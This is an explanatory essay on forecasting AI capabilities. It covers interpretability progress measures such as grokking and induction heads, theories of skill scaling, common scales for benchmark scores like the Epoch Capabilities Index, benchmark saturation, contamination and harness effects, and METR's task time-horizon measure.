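The parts of a model that will produce an ability may already be forming while the model still scores at chance, so looking inside it might reveal the ability early. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a network performs from the numbers inside it. Some look for progress measures, which are quantities taken from inside a model or its training that change gradually before an ability shows in scores. A forecaster with a good progress measure for hacking or theorem-proving could extend that curve instead of the loss curve.

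### A network that learns to add

The best-understood example is a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the transformer is the network design behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through the same pairs in every pass, or epoch.

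The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. Nothing more seemed to happen for thousands of epochs, until its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, where moving from one number to the next turns a hand by *k*/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the clock arithmetic. The network combines the angles with a school identity,

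cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

where w = 2πk/113. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

One circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, the right answer gets a score of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores from five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one that is off by 8 gets only 1.4. To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted different frequencies from the computation. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the key frequencies and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%.

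They built two progress measures from these deletions. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the circle method starts to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are deleted. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
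|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network was thus building the circle method for about 8,000 epochs before its scores on new pairs improved. Those scores jumped when it shed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this shedding to weight decay, a pressure during training that shrinks the numbers in a network. Once the circle method works, it needs smaller numbers than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalised.

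Somebody watching at epoch 5,000 could not have used restricted loss to see the jump coming, because computing it requires the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. In one of their variants, three runs that differed only in random seed ended up with three different sets of key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights can be computed without knowing these frequencies, and it fell smoothly during circuit formation. An observer could have seen from it that something was changing, but not what the network was about to learn or when. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

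### Hidden progress on parities

The term "progress measure" comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task that seems to rule out gradual learning. The network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It is not given the positions, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A network that has found only two of the positions does no better than chance, so its score shows no progress until it has found all three.

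Many kinds of network learned the task anyway. Their error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Training does not seem to have been a random search for the answer, which would have left nothing to measure before the drop. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but no network did in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it saw.

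Barak and colleagues found that each training step pushes the weights for the relevant positions slightly differently from the others. These small pushes add up long before they affect any answer. One of the researchers' measures was the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew while the error curve was flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on noise. Researchers can track it during training without knowing the solution, which they can't do with restricted loss.

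The small problems also gave some basis for forecasting when training would succeed. On them, the number of training steps grew as a power of the string length, with a larger power when more positions mattered. If the steps grew exactly as *n*³ for three positions, doubling the length would require eight times as many steps. On longer strings, however, the number of steps grew more steeply, so extending the small-scale law would have predicted success too early. This is a common problem with extrapolation, and it arose even though the researchers had chosen the task and knew its mathematics.

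### Induction heads

Both of these tasks are artificial. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a mechanism that also appears in language models trained on ordinary text. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue patterns. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds a previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the model will give "Dursley" a higher probability the next time "Mrs" appears.

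This helps with in-context learning, a model's use of material earlier in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. The gap was less than 0.22 bits early in training, grew to around 0.58 bits between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. The final gap was about the same in models of very different sizes. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning a skill such as arithmetic would affect the curve too little to see. Some predictions got worse as others improved. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at predicting later mentions of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now expected "Dursley".

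Induction heads formed during the same part of training as the ability. A score for how well a head finds earlier matches therefore helps explain the jump but is of little use for predicting it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same overlap in timing in small models trained on a simpler task, using a different measure of the heads' strength.

Olsson and colleagues did make a successful prediction from the mechanism. An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer, which would explain why one-layer models never showed the jump. They changed the design so that each token's label, which heads search by, also carried information about the token before it. A single layer could then do what had required two. If induction heads were responsible, one-layer models should now acquire the ability and deeper models might acquire it earlier, and both of these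 happened.

The evidence is weaker for large models. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads took away almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run that test on their largest models, and they had only about 15 snapshots from those models' training, so two changes could appear simultaneous without being closely connected.

Later work has examined why the timing varies. Baherwani and colleagues trace the luck they observed in small Pythia models to sparse attention patterns, in which a head has to pick out a few earlier tokens and ignore the rest. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives that, on average, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so a context twice as long takes about four times the training. Forecasters want rules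 like this, but this one applies to a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer.

### Smooth totals from separate skills

A forecaster also needs to know how individual jumps fit with a smooth overall loss. Gwern guessed that the answer was stacked sigmoids. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into mathematics in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

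Suppose each prediction depends on one skill, and the loss on that prediction is 1 bit if the model lacks the skill and zero if it has it. If the *k*th skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the first is needed in 61% of predictions, the second in 15% and the third in 7%.

| Skills learned | Average loss in bits | Loss on skill 5 | Loss on skill 50 | Loss on skill 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
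| 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first few skills, learning ten times as many cuts the average loss to about a tenth. This is a power law, like the scaling laws for loss, even though the model learns each skill in one step. More generally, if the frequency of the *k*th most common skill falls as 1/*k*^(1+α), the remaining loss falls as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of skills learned. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, loss follows the same law in model size.

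The model also gives a rule for when a skill should appear. Suppose a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it. In the table's example, a training set of a million predictions is then enough to learn about the first 78 skills, and a hundred million is enough for about 780. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. If a skill helps with one token in a billion and takes a thousand examples to learn, a network would learn it after about a trillion tokens. A forecaster could in principle make this calculation before any model had the skill, which isn't possible by fitting a curve to scores.

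Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks of the kind Barak and colleagues used, whose frequencies in the dataset followed a power law. The total loss fell smoothly, while networks learned the individual tasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. But they had built the dataset to have separate skills, and nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text or their frequencies.

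To look for such a list, they took a language model with 19 million parameters and sorted 10,000 of its correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the model. Some groups made sense, such as continuing a numbered list. Under the theory, the frequencies should fall with an exponent of about 1.08, to match how loss falls with model size. The group sizes gave 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is a weak test because small differences in the exponent imply large differences in loss. In the theory, a tenfold increase in size removes about 17% of the loss if the exponent is 1.08 and 42% if it is 1.24, and the uncertainty allows anything from 9% to 64%.

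Individual predictions also give the theory mixed support. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues can explain the gradual cases by supposing that those tokens depend on several skills, but a theory that fits both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to refute. They grant that an underlying smooth process may be the simpler explanation. They also did only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops may have been luck.

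*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of separate skills but finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. It proposes alternatives that fit some published results better, but does not claim that they fully describe scaling.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the scaling law as given and ask what it implies about skills. Much of a model's loss is unavoidable because writers could have chosen other words, and the scaling law they use puts this floor at 1.61. For a very large model, going from 100 billion to a trillion training tokens lowers the loss from about 1.95 to 1.79. That is only an 8% drop, but the avoidable part above the floor nearly halves. They assume that a model's mistakes on questions about a text rise and fall with this avoidable part, which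 would explain how a small change in loss can matter so much to a user.

Their main result is that scaling a model up about tenfold doubles the number of skills for which the theory guarantees the same competence in combination. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on 10% of short texts, each of which requires several skills drawn at random. If the texts are joined in pairs, it will make a mistake in at most 20% of the pairs. Scaling the model up about tenfold halves the loss, which brings the bound for pairs back to 10%. The theory then guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills that it guaranteed at single skills before. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 400 trillion such groups, far too many for the training text to contain them all, so the model must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

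Arora and Goyal therefore expect competence to rise gradually, while Michaud and colleagues expect each skill to appear abruptly. Total loss could fall smoothly in either case, so a smooth loss curve can't show which account is right. If text is divided into clusters such as finance, science and mathematics, Arora and Goyal's theory also can't predict how fast loss will fall within each one. Someone who wanted to know when progress in mathematics happens would still have to measure it in that field.

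### Mechanism and measurement

Nanda and colleagues found their progress measures only after the ability had appeared. They analysed a fully trained network by hand and then went back through its training. A measure chosen this way will almost inevitably change before the ability appears. A fair test would apply the measure to networks whose outcome is still unknown and count false alarms, where the measure rises but no ability follows.

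Most of the measures also apply only to one task in a small network. To get further, Nanda and colleagues suggested learning to analyse large models in the same detail, using small models to recognise fragments of a mechanism in large ones, or finding a measure that works for any task. One candidate for such a measure is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory and estimates how complex a network's current solution is. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms during training, use it to look for stages in learning. Because it is not specific to any task, it may show that a network is reorganising without showing which ability will result.

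A smooth internal measure also doesn't remove the jump in the scores. In the addition network, accuracy on new pairs still went from poor to nearly perfect, and the network would have been useless at epoch 9,000 to anyone who needed correct sums. How sudden the change looks depends partly on the graph. The cleanup phase lasted 4,600 epochs, about half as long as all the training before it, but it would look sudden on a logarithmic axis. An internal measure helps to date the rise in scores only if somebody knows the value at which scores rise, which is the kind of threshold that was missing for the loss curve.

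None of these studies correctly predicted when a large language model would gain a specific ability it still lacked. Their successful forecasts were about small networks or changes the researchers made themselves.

Those forecasts still support the best argument for studying mechanisms, which is that mechanisms can show when a trend should break. Suppose someone had measured in-context learning in larger and larger one-layer models. The scores would have stayed low, and they would naturally have concluded that the ability was not coming. Because Olsson and colleagues knew that induction heads need two steps, they could say which design change would produce it. A researcher relying on measurement alone could have found this only by trying that change, with no particular reason to choose it over any other.

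Grokking is a similar case. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general method stays equally efficient. So there should be a critical amount of data below which the network memorises instead of generalising. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would lose the ability if it was trained further on too few examples, and that a network trained on close to the critical amount would generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Extrapolating the accuracy curve, which had reached 100%, would not have predicted the later fall.

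Developers of large models can train on the same text several times when they run short of new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a scaling law for this case. The premise is that repeated passes don't add new examples of rare skills, so the gain from a larger model should depend on how much distinct text is available. A curve fitted while text was plentiful would then overestimate the gain once text ran short. This forecast depends on a theory with only modest support in real language models, but people can check the cause it proposes and the condition under which it applies.

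A mechanism of this kind gives only a condition. To make a claim about the pace of progress, a forecaster also needs to know when developers will run out of new text or adopt a different design, and a network's internal workings contain no information about that.

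## Putting benchmark scores on a common scale

Most published charts of AI progress plot benchmark scores against release dates. A score of 60% means that the model got 60% of the tasks right, so it depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark's designers included. If 40 of a benchmark's 100 problems require reading a diagram, the first model that can read diagrams may gain 40 points at once, but it would gain only 5 if the designers had included five such problems.

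A percentage point therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Suppose that ability grows at a constant rate of one unit a year, and that scores follow the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks, with difficulties of 0 and 3.

| Year | Ability | Score, easier benchmark | Gain in points | Score, harder benchmark | Gain in points |
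|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | 0.2% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 2% | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 12% | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 27% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 50% | 23 |

Progress on the easier benchmark seems to speed up for the first few years and then slow down, while progress on the harder one seems to speed up every year. In year 7, one analyst could report that AI progress is stalling and another, using the same models, that it is accelerating, even though ability is growing exactly as fast as before.

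### The case against talk of acceleration

Saying that progress has accelerated means comparing two differences, such as this year's gain and last year's. That requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. Many useful scales give only an order. Geologists, for example, rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. The difference in hardness between diamond at 10 and corundum at 9 is much larger than the difference between corundum and topaz at 8, so subtracting the ranks doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than another.

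Critics of benchmark charts argue that a model with a higher score is probably better at the kind of task tested, but that the score doesn't establish how much better. The data would fit equally well if someone stretched some parts of the axis and squeezed others, which can bend a straight line upward or downward. There is no independent measure of ability to determine which version is right. On this view, most claims that AI is accelerating, or is halfway to some human level, have no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale.

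The objection also applies to Elo ratings and loss, which have real units but whose relation to general ability is just as unknown. Averaging over many benchmarks may not help either. Researchers build new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the distortions may all be in the same direction.

Some claims stay true however the scores are rescaled, as long as higher scores stay higher. These include rankings, milestones such as the first model to solve a given problem, and time lags. If a closed model reaches a score in October and an open model reaches it the following June, the open model is eight months behind on that benchmark.

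### Joining many benchmarks

The most developed attempt at a better scale borrows item response theory from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to whole benchmarks with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. Capability here is a latent ability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Apart from the slope, this is the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent.

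Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the first, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, so A is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B is one unit above it. On the second, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so B is two units below that benchmark's difficulty and C is level with it. C is therefore four units above A. If the second benchmark had a slope of 2, B would be only one unit below C, and C would be three units above A. The distances between models depend on the slopes, and finding the slopes requires several models tested on both benchmarks.

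Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by the same number, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved, so the team fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

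The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines all other scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the original paper and its researchers helped to write it, but the index is Epoch's own. In June 2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch keeps long-saturated tests such as WinoGrande and MMLU because they extend the series back to early models, as its staff explained in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

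The index now comes with uncertainty estimates, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes to a Bayesian version of the model. In a table from September 2026, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, each with a 90% interval about six points across. These intervals are too wide to rank the three models, and each covers about five months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch estimates the frontier advances. Some weak early models have much wider intervals, such as one from April 2023 with a value of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72.

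Old values also change when new data are added, because Epoch refits everything together. A chart that combines values from different editions of the index may show a change that came only from the refit.

### What the common scale assumes

The formula simplifies by representing each model's capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on average. It can't show progress in areas that the benchmarks leave out. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a score for that field, as its *Domain-specific ECI* describes.

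The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark's weight would nearly double without adding information. Finnveden's average over the GPT-3 benchmarks gave arithmetic too much weight in the same way.

Claims about pace depend most on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. This assumption gives the scale its equal intervals. On a logistic curve, a gain from 99% to 99.9% counts 2.3 times as much as a gain from 50% to 73%. On the cumulative bell curve, which looks almost the same in the middle, it counts only 1.2 times as much. It is hard to tell which curve is right from scores near the ends of the range, because there are so few failures or successes to count.

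Epoch nonetheless says the scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of scores over time indicates faster or slower progress. There is good reason to take this seriously, because a unit of capability has a definite meaning on the tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, whether the model was weak or strong to begin with.

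Ho and colleagues used no dates or compute figures to fit the scale, yet capability rose roughly in a straight line with time and with the logarithm of training compute. Capability also predicted the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, as measured by the testing organisation METR. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the others, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. An arbitrary mixture of distortions would probably not have produced these patterns.

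This agreement still doesn't show which unit is the true one. The steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 are almost equal on the capability scale, at 0.49 and 0.56. By the fitted relation, the time horizon would grow about 6-fold in the first step and about 8-fold in the second, so the second step is roughly eight times as large as the first when measured in hours. The two measures rank models almost identically, yet progress looks steady on the capability scale and accelerates steeply in hours. Epoch's reply therefore holds for a claim about the odds of success on benchmark tasks, but it doesn't establish that "capability" in some wider sense rose by equal amounts.

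Some uses of the scale don't need a meaningful unit. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. In three families of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Dividing the second figure by the first cancels the capability units and gives a yearly reduction in compute of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But this result depends on capability rising linearly with log compute, and the slopes of the three families differed so much that the plausible range ran from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

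### How the instrument changes

Comparisons over time assume that the tests stay the same, but the set of tests in an index changes. Ho and colleagues found a possible acceleration in their data starting in April 2024, and more than half of the benchmarks they list came out in that month or later. If the newer benchmarks differ in kind from the older ones, that difference may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Their detection method also found false accelerations in an average of 38% of simulations in which the rate never changed. They recommend using it to flag possible changes, which researchers can then check against other evidence.

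Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). With scores this high, the benchmark can show little further progress, however fast models improve.

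Designers can delay saturation by including tasks of very different difficulty, but this makes the score noisier. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, with a fixed number of questions, a wider spread leaves fewer at each level of difficulty. Questions of nearly equal difficulty separate similar models well but become useless within a generation or two of models. A steep rise in scores on such a benchmark may only mean that models were passing through the narrow range it covers.

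Faulty tasks lower the score that a perfect solver would get on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, with tests that check whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%.

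OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, which is known as contamination. Some of the tests also reject correct solutions, so high scores are hard to interpret: a model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a test that another correct solution would fail. Contamination can also look like progress, because later models are more likely to have been trained on a published test. A model that can solve half the problems unaided and has memorised a fifth of all the problems will score about 60%.

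FrontierMath also had many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions. The corrections can't explain most of such a large rise, but uncorrected errors could easily have produced a false plateau. If all those errors had caused the scoring to reject the right answer, scores would have stopped at about 58%, and models would have seemed to reach their limit.

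A model's score can depend as much on the harness, the software around the model during a test, as on the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. On a chart that shows earlier models with the standard harness and Astra with the other, the 37-point difference between the harnesses would look like progress between models.

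Whether the harness effect of 37 points is large depends on the scale. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, and the rise from there to 62.7% is much larger than the harness effect in percentage points but smaller in logistic units (5.8 against 6.4). Near the ceiling, a difference of less than one point can reverse the logistic comparison. If Astra had scored 99% instead of 99.9% with OpenAI's features, the harness effect would have been only 4.1 units, smaller than the 5.8-unit rise.

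The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score still indicates what the system can do with tools made for it, which may be what a customer wants to know. Benchmark collections often mix scores from such different conditions. Ho and colleagues left out harnesses built for a single benchmark, but when a model had results under several settings, they used the best one.

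### Linking old tests to new ones

When a benchmark wears out or its makers revise it, somebody has to relate the new scores to the old. Linking does this through models or tasks that the two versions share. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, examined how well the public record supports such links. One of his tests concerned versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. For the seven models measured on both, he fitted

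log₂(new horizon) = a + β × log₂(old horizon)

and got β = 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If β were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

Suppose four successive models have horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes on the old version and 10, 23, 53 and 123 minutes on the new one. Someone who takes early models from the old table and later ones from the new table will see growth speed up at the join only because the version changed. Multiplying the new values by a constant so that the two series meet removes the jump but not the change in growth rate. A doubling time of 7 months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with a confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months. It is safer to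 use one version for every model.

The estimate is uncertain. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, and the method wrongly treats the old horizons as exact. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 shared models with the same noise and spread as these seven. His result is therefore a good reason not to assume that the versions differ by a constant factor, but a poor basis for converting horizons from one version to the other.

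His second test compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer choices. For the six models scored on both, the slope was 0.98 in logistic units, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Whether the new test appears to preserve the old scale or stretch it therefore depends on the units. With only six models, the interval around 0.98 runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so a substantial stretch is possible even in logistic units.

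Costa also counted how often different measurements cover the same models. He selected 62 systems, of which 27 were closed and 35 had openly available weights. Estimates of training compute existed for all the open models but only eight of the closed ones, and for none of the closed models released in 2026. METR's time horizons existed for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, so within his sample, any claim about how the time horizon grows with training compute depends on those seven. The gaps are not random, because developers have stopped publishing compute figures for the models that people most want to forecast.

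Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52, and they can't confirm one another the way results from separate groups could. Costa chose the systems for a study of compute and capability, and he warns that his percentages describe this sample, not the whole field. Someone who started from programming benchmarks would have found a different concentration. His figures are most useful as a reminder to count independent groups of researchers instead of data points.

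### Checks for a benchmark chart

A reader can carry out most of these checks with a calculator and the notes under the chart.

- Convert each score *p* to ln(p/(1 − p)) and plot it again. For a multiple-choice test with four options, first subtract 25 points and divide by 0.75, so that guessing counts as zero. If the speed-up or slowdown disappears, it depended on the scale. Give little weight to scores below 5% or above 95% on either plot.
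- Find the number of tasks, *n*. The standard error of a score is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a score of 50% is 8 points with 43 tasks and 2 points with 500. As a rough rule, two scores have to differ by nearly three times that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
- Compare the test conditions of the first and last points, including the harness, the number of attempts and the version of the benchmark. If the version changed, look for models that took both and see whether they cover the whole range of scores. A single shared model can align two series but can't show whether one is stretched.
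- If scores have stopped rising below 100%, look for an audit of the tasks before concluding that models have stopped improving. If they have risen sharply, look for results on newly written tasks of the same kind, which the models can't have memorised.
- For an index, ask whether the bend remains when its makers leave out the benchmarks that appeared around the same time.
- Try to restate the claim in months, in compute or as a milestone. "Open models reach this score eight months after closed ones" needs no unit of ability. "Progress has doubled" does, and whoever says it should be able to name the unit and show that the result holds on at least one other reasonable scale.

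## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of skilled human work, a unit most people have a feel for. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to the forum post *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, METR hopes to develop an "omnibenchmark" that could rate roughly any model on roughly any task in this unit. But The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks behind METR's well-known chart cover only programming and AI research.

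### From timed work to a curve

Version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR recruits software engineers, times their attempts at each task, usually about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

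The model then attempts each task several times without help. How long it takes doesn't count. Finally METR fits a logistic curve,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where *p* is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, and α and β are constants for that model. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At the 80% horizon the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

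Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 44 tasks. Twenty take people about an hour (64 minutes), twenty take about four hours (256 minutes) and four take about 17 hours (1,024 minutes). The model solves 18, 15 and 2 tasks in these groups respectively, or 90%, 75% and 50%. The logarithms of the odds are 2.20, 1.10 and 0, which happen to lie on a straight line. They fall by 0.55 each time the task length doubles, so β is 0.55 and α is 5.49. The 50% horizon is 17 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

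Now change only the result on the four longest tasks and fit the curve again.

| Longest tasks solved, out of four | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 17 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 3 | 62 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | nearly 100,000 hours | 16 hours |

One more success raises the 50% horizon from 17 hours to 62. If the model solves all four, it doesn't usually fail at any length in the data, so the curve reaches 50% only at a length absurdly far beyond the longest task. The 80% horizon changes much less in the first three rows because more of the tasks are near that length.

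### The series and its ceiling

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates ranging from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives intermediate estimates of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

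The last of these figures was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Lee thinks it did much to create an impression that progress was speeding up. But David Rein, a METR researcher, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are a little more precise than either model's estimate, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

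The intervals have widened because the test has so few long tasks. Version 1.1 (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has also had to guess human times more often for the long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound set by the limits of the test.

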